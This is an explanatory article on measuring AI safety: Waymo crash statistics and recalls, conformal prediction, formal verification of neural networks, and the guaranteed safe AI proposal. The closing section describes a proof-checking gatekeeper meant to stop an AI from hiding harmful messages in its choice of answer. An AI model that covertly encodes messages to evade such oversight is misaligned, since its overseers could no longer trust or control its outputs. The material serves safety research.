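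Five non-Waymo vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers may be no better at this task. But a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars at once.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the recorded violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports six violations in Atlanta and 19 in Austin, including one while a pupil was crossing the road. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, so a count of the school buses its cars encountered would make this claim easier to judge.

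A separate recall in 2026 covered Waymo cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. NHTSA reports that Waymo restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix. Such investigations can uncover a dangerous behaviour before it has injured enough people to affect the average injury rate.

### Old miles and new software

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same across all trials. Waymo's total combines many software releases, and the school-bus fault shows that a release can introduce a new failure.

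Waymo replaced the faulty release after 11 weeks. Its cars now drive about 4 million miles a week, so a release used for 11 weeks would cover about 44 million miles. Human drivers would have about nine serious crashes over that distance, so a release with none would show a clear improvement over them. But human drivers would have only about one fatal crash, so evaluators could learn little about the release's rate of fatal crashes before Waymo replaced it.

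The combined record can also hide a decline. Suppose a new release has serious crashes as often as people do and adds nine in 44 million miles. Waymo's total would rise from 3 to 12, while the number expected from human drivers would rise from 58 to 67:

12 / 67 − 1 ≈ −82%

The headline would still report 82% fewer serious crashes, although the cars on the road were no safer than human drivers.

Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly combine data from different versions of a technology, such as emergency brakes from several manufacturers, and that splitting the data would make the estimates less precise. Miles driven on older software remain relevant if an update changes little. But evaluators have to judge how relevant they are by considering the software, because crash data can't show this until the new version has driven many miles.

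### Safety cases

Companies in high-risk industries address this problem with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones that engineers can test. For example, the claim that a car will wait for a school bus depends on at least four others:

- The car recognises the bus and its signals.
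- It predicts correctly what the bus will do.
- Its rule about blocking priority vehicles does not override the duty to wait.
- A remote assistant gives the right answer if the car asks for help.

Evidence for the first claim, such as a high perception score, does not support the other three. Waymo's 2025 fault involved the second and third claims, and the Austin incident in January involved the fourth.

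Waymo's main claim in its safety case is that its driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. The company groups possible hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or Waymo's operation of the fleet. It sets acceptance criteria for these hazards and tests each proposed release against them. Waymo explains in the safety case why meeting the criteria is enough, and an independent analysis examines whether the process is appropriate. Crash data collected after release help Waymo check whether the process works.

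Simulations can provide evidence about situations too rare or dangerous to wait for on the road. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulated cars and people behave. Engineers can sometimes add mathematical evidence, such as a proof that a property holds for every input in a range, or prediction ranges that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate.

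A safety case can fail if the people who write it overlook a hazard or test it badly. The Waymo cars that drove past school buses were running a software release that had passed the company's approval process. But a written argument gives engineers and regulators specific claims to challenge. After an update, they can identify which claims it affects instead of discarding all the old evidence or trusting all of it.

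OpenAI adopted safety cases for its AI models in November 2026, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its arguments will be harder to check against experience than Waymo's. Waymo can divide its crashes by the miles its cars drive and compare the result with human driving. There is no agreed equivalent of a mile for an AI model that people use for thousands of different tasks, and some of the most serious risks have no human failure rate for comparison.

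## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A classifier usually gives one answer per case, however uncertain that answer is. Conformal prediction turns this output into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often, on average, the set will contain the right one. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues began developing it in the late 1990s. It works with any model, even one whose inner workings nobody understands, and needs only a modest number of cases with known answers.

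Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained neural networks to sort images of skin lesions into seven conditions, including common moles and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The networks were right about 78% of the time. If such a classifier gives a doctor one diagnosis per image, the doctor knows that more than one in five are wrong, but not which ones. The classifier also attaches a probability to each diagnosis, but neural networks are often overconfident, so diagnoses given a probability of 90% may be right much less often. Conformal prediction uses these probabilities without assuming they are accurate.

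### From scores to sets

Suppose a clinic wants sets that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. It accepts a miss rate of α = 0.1. It collects n = 99 images with known diagnoses, none of which the developers used for training. These are the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

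1. Run the classifier on each calibration image and calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means a bad error.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find number k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new image, calculate the score that each diagnosis would have if it were correct. Output every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

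If the threshold is 0.85, for example, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. The table shows three invented images.

| | Mole | Melanoma | Benign keratosis | Other four together | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 96% | 2% | 1% | 1% | mole |
| Unclear image | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% | mole, melanoma |
| Very unclear image | 38% | 28% | 22% | 12% | mole, melanoma, benign keratosis |

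The size of the set therefore tells the doctor something about how uncertain the classifier is.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Random draws from the same population of patients satisfy this assumption.

Imagine that we already knew the new patient's correct diagnosis and could calculate its score. There would then be 100 scores. By exchangeability, the new one is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest, or any other rank up to the 100th, if no two scores are equal. If it is among the 90 lowest, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it can't be higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, and the correct diagnosis is in the set. If it ranks 91st or higher, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, and the set misses the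 correct diagnosis. Therefore

chance that the set contains the correct diagnosis = 90 / 100

Ties can only raise this chance. In general, it is k / (n + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that this is never below 1 − α and, without ties, exceeds 1 − α by at most 1 / (n + 1).

The proof doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. If its probabilities were random noise, the sets would still contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but only because each of the seven diagnoses would have a 90% chance of being included. The average set would then contain 6.3 diagnoses. Coverage alone can't show which of two classifiers is better, so evaluators also need to compare the sizes of their sets.

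### What 90% means

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn as well as over patients. In practice, a clinic calibrates once and uses the same threshold for thousands of patients, so an unlucky draw affects all of them. If the cases are independent, the clinic's actual coverage varies around 90% with

standard deviation = √(α(1 − α) / (n + 2)) = √(0.09 / 101) ≈ 3 percentage points

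About one clinic in six would have coverage below 87%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation of coverage falls to about 1 percentage point. A clinic that can't collect more cases can instead raise its threshold to the 95th smallest of its 99 scores. It can then be about 97% confident that its coverage is at least 90%, but its prediction sets will be larger.

A doctor might also not realize that sets with only one diagnosis can be right less than 90% of the time. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a classifier with only two possible answers, benign and malignant. It could reach 90% coverage by giving a correct single answer in 80% of cases, a wrong single answer in 10%, and both answers in 10%. It could also reach 90% by giving both answers in 90% of cases and a single answer in the other 10%, with all of those single answers wrong.

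Real classifiers tend to do better than this. In the skin data, single-diagnosis sets were right more often than the guarantee required, but this was due to the classifier's own confidence estimates, which doctors could have used directly. Many sets also gave doctors little help in deciding on treatment. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven conditions into benign and malignant, most sets contained both kinds.

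The guarantee also depends on the labels used for calibration. If doctors disagree about a case, calibrating on their most common diagnosis ignores the others. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) compared prediction sets for skin conditions with the full spread of plausible diagnoses. Sets calibrated on the most common diagnosis covered about 62% of that spread, against a target of 73%. Correcting the shortfall raised the average set size from 2.66 to 4.57 diagnoses.

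### Groups that the average hides

An average of 90% is compatible with very poor coverage for some patients. If coverage is 95% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest, the average is still

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

In the skin data, coverage was above the target for common moles but below it for every other condition, including melanoma. Moles are so common that they largely determine the threshold. A doctor would want the opposite, since a missed melanoma is much more dangerous than a missed mole.

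Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for every individual patient, given everything the classifier knows about that patient. This is impossible without further assumptions. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), a method that predicts a number, such as a blood pressure, from data that vary continuously can guarantee such coverage only by giving intervals of infinite expected length. Roughly, this is because the calibration data contain nobody exactly like the new patient. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, the data can't rule out that this patient is an exception, so a method that must guarantee coverage for every patient can exclude almost no values.

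A clinic can achieve coverage for each group if it defines the groups in advance, splits the calibration cases by group, and calculates a separate threshold for each. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) applied this method to six skin types, using a collection of 16,577 photographs. A clinic can also calibrate by diagnosis, comparing a new case's melanoma score only with the melanoma scores of known melanomas. On average, at least 90% of melanomas will then have "melanoma" in their prediction sets.

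These remedies need a lot of data. Separate thresholds for every combination of six skin types and seven conditions would require 42 calibration sets, or 4,158 images at 99 each, and some combinations are very rare. If a group had 20 cases, the standard deviation of its actual coverage would be more than 6 percentage points. With fewer than nine cases, the method has to output every diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a clinic with that many extra images should use them to improve the classifier instead.

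### When patients or equipment change

Exchangeability fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues showed this with a second set of networks, which they trained and calibrated to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals. On slides from two other hospitals, coverage fell below the guaranteed level. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage.

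Coverage also failed when the images came from the original hospitals but the researchers changed the proportion with tumours. This kind of distribution shift is easy to overlook. Suppose coverage is 95% for moles and 70% for melanomas. If 20% of lesions are melanomas, overall coverage is 90%. At a specialist clinic where half are melanomas, overall coverage is 82.5%, even with the same classifier and camera.

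If the clinic knows the new mix, it can weight the calibration cases to match. For less predictable changes, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a bound on how much coverage can be lost:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁ × d₁ + … + wₙ × dₙ)

Here w is each calibration case's share of the total weight, and d measures how much the distribution of the model's errors would change if that case traded places with the new one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose half the calibration images come from an old camera, with d = 0.2, and half from the camera now in use, with d = 0. With equal weights, the guarantee drops from 90% to about 80%. If each image from the old camera counts a tenth as much as one from the current camera, the guarantee is about 88%, but the threshold then depends mostly on half the images and is less stable. The clinic usually can't measure d, so it has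 to judge which images are still relevant.

Online versions respond to errors as they happen. After each case, they adjust the miss rate used to calculate the next threshold:

next rate = current rate + 0.01 × (0.1 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't. A miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. The two adjustments balance when one set in ten misses, so long-run coverage approaches 90% even if the patients keep changing. But this is an average over time, and coverage can be poor for weeks after a sudden change. The method also has to learn the right answer soon after each prediction. It would be of little use in breast screening, where it can take two years to discover a missed cancer.

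### Do the sets help people?

A prediction set can contain the right label even when the classifier's top prediction is wrong. In four cancer classification tasks, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that the set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases that the models misclassified. One patient had an aggressive type of tumour that needs prompt treatment. The top prediction was "indeterminate", which could have delayed treatment, but the set also included the aggressive type.

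The benefit can be greatest for rare conditions. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) used a model to distinguish Parkinson's disease, a rarer group of similar disorders, and healthy people. The model's single answers were right for 89% of records overall but only 10% of those with the rarer disorders. Conformal sets included the right label for 98% of the records with the rarer disorders. The sets contained 1.85 of the three possible labels on average, so in many cases someone still had to choose between two.

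*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people choose better with such sets. The researchers randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: recognising objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The conformal sets were calibrated to contain the right answer about as often as the three-answer lists.

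People with conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. For emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with three answers. The sets were smaller on average, and they helped most when they contained a single answer. In a follow-up, the researchers used the same model but raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 answers, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

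The sets made people significantly faster at classifying names, but on the emotion task people without help had the shortest average time. As with many combinations of people and AI, people with sets did better than unaided people, but the model alone did better still on two of the three tasks, including the emotion task, where its accuracy was 67.2%. The trial's test of models is now mainly of historical interest, but its comparison of equally reliable lists is still informative.

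### Long sets and distorted images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave people a harder task in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Each of 599 participants labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help, and the others saw either the model's top prediction, its top ten predictions, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. The researchers had distorted 12 of each participant's photographs with blur, artificial snow or frost. The table shows the share of correct answers. Its last two rows cover distorted images that were also difficult for the model.

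| Images | No help | Top prediction | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult, with about 30 labels per set | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Difficult, with about 91 labels per set | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On the difficult images, people shown a prediction set did better than those shown the top prediction or the top ten, which were usually wrong. But where the sets averaged 91 labels, people without any help did just as well. On easy distorted images, people shown a set did worst of the three groups that had help, at 80% against 90% for those shown only the top prediction.

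The sets and the lists of ten also slowed people slightly. Participants often overlooked the right label when it was shown, probably because there was so much to read. Unlike the conformal group, the top-prediction and top-ten groups also saw the model's stated confidence. The sets' good results on distorted images may not carry over to other changes. The coverage guarantee didn't apply to the distorted images, although the sets chosen for the trial still contained the right label for 90% of the difficult ones.

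### Equal coverage, unequal help

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports another trial, which tested whether separate thresholds for each group make decisions fairer. The researchers recruited 600 people for three tasks: recognising someone's occupation from a photograph, recognising it from a biography, and identifying the emotion in an actor's voice. Some participants had no help, some had ordinary conformal sets, and some had sets with equal coverage for each group of people pictured, described or heard. The rest had sets made by a different method.

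The table shows how much the sets multiplied the odds of a correct answer, compared with no help. For example, if people are right half the time without help, a figure of 1.34 means the sets raise their accuracy to about 57%.

| | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of younger people | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs of older people | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Biographies of women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
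| Biographies of men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Women's voices | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Men's voices | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Equalising coverage widened the gap between groups on all three tasks. This is probably because raising coverage for a group on which the model performs poorly requires adding more answers to its sets, and longer sets are less helpful. In the photograph task, the largest difference in average set size between age groups rose from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. Several figures are uncertain, and the 0.91 for older people is not clear evidence of harm, but the pattern was the same in each task.

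Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes instead. Coverage would then generally be unequal, so sets for the difficult group would miss the right answer more often. As with Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, developers have to decide which kind of equality matters most for the decision at hand.

None of these trials involved doctors or other experts doing their own work. A later trial, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), limited players of a wildfire-fighting game to a set of actions chosen with the help of AI. It suggests that people and AI can do better together than either does alone, but it tested only this simple game.

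*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for an expert to act on a prediction set is not well defined. Suppose a dermatologist takes a tissue sample whenever the chance of melanoma is above 5%. The set "mole, melanoma" doesn't show whether that chance is 3% or 60%. A well-calibrated probability would be more useful for this decision, although calibration is harder to guarantee than coverage.

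### Removing claims from a chatbot's answer

A chatbot can word an answer in so many ways that listing every plausible answer is impractical. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction by removing doubtful claims from an answer until the rest is likely to be correct. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the method. A program splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, for example by checking whether the model repeats it when asked again. For each calibration question, the claims are checked by people or against a reference text, and the question's score is the highest confidence given to any false claim. The threshold is again the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, and the chatbot keeps only claims with higher confidence.

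With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the earlier proof applies almost unchanged. The highest-scoring false claim in a new answer has at least a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the threshold, in which case the program removes it and every other false claim.

True claims go too. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a chatbot writes a short biography of a scientist.

| Claim | Confidence | True? | Kept? |
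|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Vienna | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| Studied physics | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Won a Nobel Prize | 0.70 | no | no |
| Taught in Graz | 0.60 | yes | no |
| Had two children | 0.40 | yes | no |

The result is correct but omits half of the true information. An empty answer would also satisfy the guarantee, so researchers judge these methods by how many claims they keep at a given level of reliability.

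The loss depends heavily on the model. If each of ten claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the whole answer is correct only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the confidence scores contained no information, the program would have to cut the answer to two claims to reach 90%. With a 99% chance for each claim, all ten could stay. Better confidence scores also help, because they let the program remove false claims while discarding fewer true ones.

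Removing claims one by one works for lists of facts but can ruin an argument. If a program deletes the third step of a calculation, the fourth may still be true but no longer follows from the steps before it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a remedy, coherent factuality, which keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it. This requires a reliable map of the dependencies between steps, which may not be available in practice.

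*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards complete answers whose claims all have high enough confidence, rather than deleting claims afterwards. This kept correctness close to the target level and produced more useful answers than deletion, especially when claims depended on each other.

Other recent methods use the same "90%" label for different guarantees. *IntroConformal* (2026) limits the average share of unsupported claims in descriptions of images. A 10% limit would still allow one false claim in every ten-claim description. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) produces several answers and guarantees, with a set probability, that at least one is correct, but the user must work out which one. That could be a serious drawback for medical advice, since participants in the Oxford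 trial were poor at picking out a chatbot's correct suggestions.

The basic guarantee for claims is also an average, taken over questions. A chatbot calibrated on a mixture of easy and hard topics could meet a 90% target and still make frequent errors about rare diseases. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to each question to reduce this unevenness, but its formal guarantee is still an average. If users start asking different kinds of questions, or the developer replaces the model, someone has to check a new set of answers and calibrate again.

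## Proving properties of a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do, for every input in a stated range. Testing can't show this for a neural network, because even a small range contains far more inputs than anyone could try. A conformal guarantee limits only the average error rate, so it can't exclude an error on any particular input. Some of the first neural networks that researchers formally verified were designed to keep drones from hitting other aircraft.

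### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of an early prototype. The work is now mainly of historical interest, but the ACAS Xu networks remain a standard test for verification tools.

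Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

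One property is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols, whenever

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v(own) ≥ 980 and v(other) ≥ 960

the scores satisfy

score(clear of conflict) > lowest of the other four scores

Here ρ is the distance in feet and v is speed in feet per second. θ is the direction of the other aircraft and ψ is its heading relative to the drone's, both in radians. When ψ is near π (3.14), the two aircraft face each other.

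Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tested, in just under eight hours of computing. Another property failed. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advisory or give "clear of conflict". The solver found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the researchers expected retraining to fix it.

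### Splitting each unit into two cases

The networks consist of simple units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each of them calculates a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

To prove a property, the solver searches for a counterexample, such as an approaching aircraft for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. If a complete search finds none, the property holds.

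The search would be easy if we knew which side of zero each unit was on, because each unit would then follow one of two linear rules:

active: x ≥ 0 and output = x

inactive: x ≤ 0 and output = 0

Linear programming can quickly determine whether any input satisfies a set of linear rules. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

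Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids most of these combinations. It lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units, which fixes many of them as always active or always inactive. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network.

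### Why simple bounds are loose

Today's leading verifiers rely on bound propagation. They start with the range of each input and calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can take. If the range of the final scores is narrow enough to satisfy the property, this completes the proof without any splitting.

The simplest version, interval arithmetic, treats each range separately. Suppose x is between 0 and 1 and a network calculates

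ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. But interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, because it records only that each term is between 0 and 1, not that both come from the same x. Units in real networks also share inputs, so the computed ranges are wider than the true ones, and the excess width grows from layer to layer.

A verifier can keep more of this information by bounding each unit with formulas in x instead of plain numbers. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is exactly x, so the difference is x − x = 0. If x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) has a kink at zero, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

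x / 2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1) / 2

The difference is then at most (x + 1) / 2 − x / 2 = 0.5, and at least −0.5. These bounds are twice as tight as those from interval arithmetic, but still not 0.

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose. Splitting at x = 0 shows that the difference is always 0, because both terms equal x when x is at least 0 and equal 0 otherwise. In a large network, the verifier splits one unit or input range, recalculates the bounds, and splits again wherever they are still too loose to decide whether the property holds. It continues until it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

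### How large a network?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. The table shows how many cases it settled with a proof or a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Settled by the winner |
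|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Predicting power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 68 |
| Classifying photographs into 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

Two other tools also settled every ACAS Xu case, with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, some of these cases had taken days or never finished.

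A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 cases are easier than the network's size suggests because they let only one pixel of an image vary, so the values of most units can change only a little. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, are much harder to bound because they multiply values that both depend on the input. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and nobody is close to verifying a chatbot's whole network this way.

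Researchers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One benchmark measured the certified accuracy of networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no small change alters the answer. When each colour value could change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A wider network had an ordinary accuracy of 85.4% and a certified accuracy of 60.3%.

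The wider network may not be less robust. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the first. If all of these images were safe from small changes, the certified figures would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the first, reversing their order. When the limit was 8 brightness levels, even ordinary accuracy was about 57%.

Verifiers can have bugs. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for wrong results or missing counterexamples, including one penalty for the winner. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is hard to check unless another tool finds one. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark's makers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples,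 so a faulty proof might go unnoticed.

### Adding noise

Randomised smoothing avoids examining a network's internal calculations, so it also works for very large networks. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and gives the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives this answer with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

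radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9,

radius = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

To see why, imagine a network whose answer changes at a flat boundary, and an attacker who moves the image straight towards it. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the near side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original image. More than half the copies stay on the near side until the attacker has moved the image that far. The proof shows this is the worst case, so any other network with the same p is at least as safe.

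The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker can change every value by about 0.012, or 3 of 255 brightness levels, within a radius of 0.64.

The guarantee is statistical because p has to be estimated from noisy copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, the rule of three used for crash rates gives a p of at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and a radius of about 1.37. A radius of 2 would take about 95,000 copies, all with the same answer. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but the added noise makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p and ordinary accuracy. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original network to save computing time loses it.

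### What a proof leaves out

The ACAS Xu proofs concern the networks' advice, not what happens to the aircraft. In the head-on case above, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the 1,800 feet between them in less than a second. Even if the drone immediately made a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, it would move only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The property also allows any turn, including one in the wrong direction. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that following the advice prevents collisions. Such a proof would also have to cover the sensors, the drone's response and the other aircraft's behaviour.

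Researchers can include some of these surroundings in the proof. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns the stability of a controller for a small flying robot, and the two best tools settled all 80 cases. But the benchmark modeled the robot's physics with another neural network, trained to approximate it, so the results apply to the real robot only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

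Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the standard 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1, because the format can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change a network's output. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited such errors to construct images that a network misclassified, although the network had been verified as robust on them. The verifier Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that they could not fully guarantee its results.

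The competition's organisers tightened their rules on counterexamples in 2026. A counterexample must now satisfy the original input limits exactly, and it can disprove another tool's result only if the network breaks the property when run in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to the boundary may still depend on the software used. Some verifiers account for rounding in their calculations, which solves the problem if the deployed network runs as they assume.

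There is a larger gap between the changes that proofs cover and those that occur in practice. Limits of 1 or 2 brightness levels are convenient to state, but fog, glare or a sticker on a road sign can change pixels by far more without changing what the sign means to a driver. One benchmark considers a camera moving through a room, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second neural network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, so a proof covers every slant that network can produce, but not kinds of handwriting it never learned.

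Text raises the same problem. A 2026 benchmark tests a small classifier that recognises, among other things, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's makers wrote variations of each question and converted each variation into a list of 30 numbers. Verifiers then try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box around those lists. A new wording might fall outside the box, and the points inside it needn't correspond to any sentence.

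### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework that would extend proofs from an AI system to its surroundings. They called it guaranteed safe AI. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, it has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a specification, which defines which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

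A powerful AI would not act directly. It would propose actions, and a gatekeeper would let through only those with a proof.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that the world model needn't predict exactly what will happen, as long as it is right about the limits of what can happen. Suppose an AI controls the water in a tank, and the level must never exceed 100 centimetres. Under the world model, the level could rise by up to 10 centimetres in the next minute, whatever the AI does, and by up to 5 more before a simple backup controller can stop it.

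at 80 cm: 80 + 10 + 5 = 95, so the AI may continue

at 88 cm: 88 + 10 + 5 = 103, so the backup takes over at once

In the second case, the level reaches at most 93 centimetres. Each minute, the gatekeeper only has to prove that the backup could still recover. This proof doesn't require predicting the exact level or knowing how the AI chose its action. Sensors can also compare the real level with the model's limits and trigger the backup if the model is wrong.

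The proof can also show that a probability is below some limit, for example that the tank has at most a 1% chance of getting too warm. To keep an AI from hiding a harmful message in its choice among many acceptable solutions, the gatekeeper can demand a proof that the proposed solution is the only one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline. Because anyone can check the proofs, rival companies or countries could rely on them without trusting each other.

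### Can anyone specify the world and harm?

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs about the physical world can only concern simplified, uncertain descriptions of it. In Dickson's example of NASA's Perseverance Mars lander, engineers could verify that the software had no bugs, but not that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. In the tank example, a burst pipe could raise the water by 40 centimetres in a minute, and the proof would be useless if the world model had ruled this out.

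Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that the framework shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Harm may be even harder to specify mathematically than the world. A water level is a number, but nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot misleads its users or a business plan is unfair to workers. An AI that optimises for a flawed formula might also find harmful actions that satisfy it.

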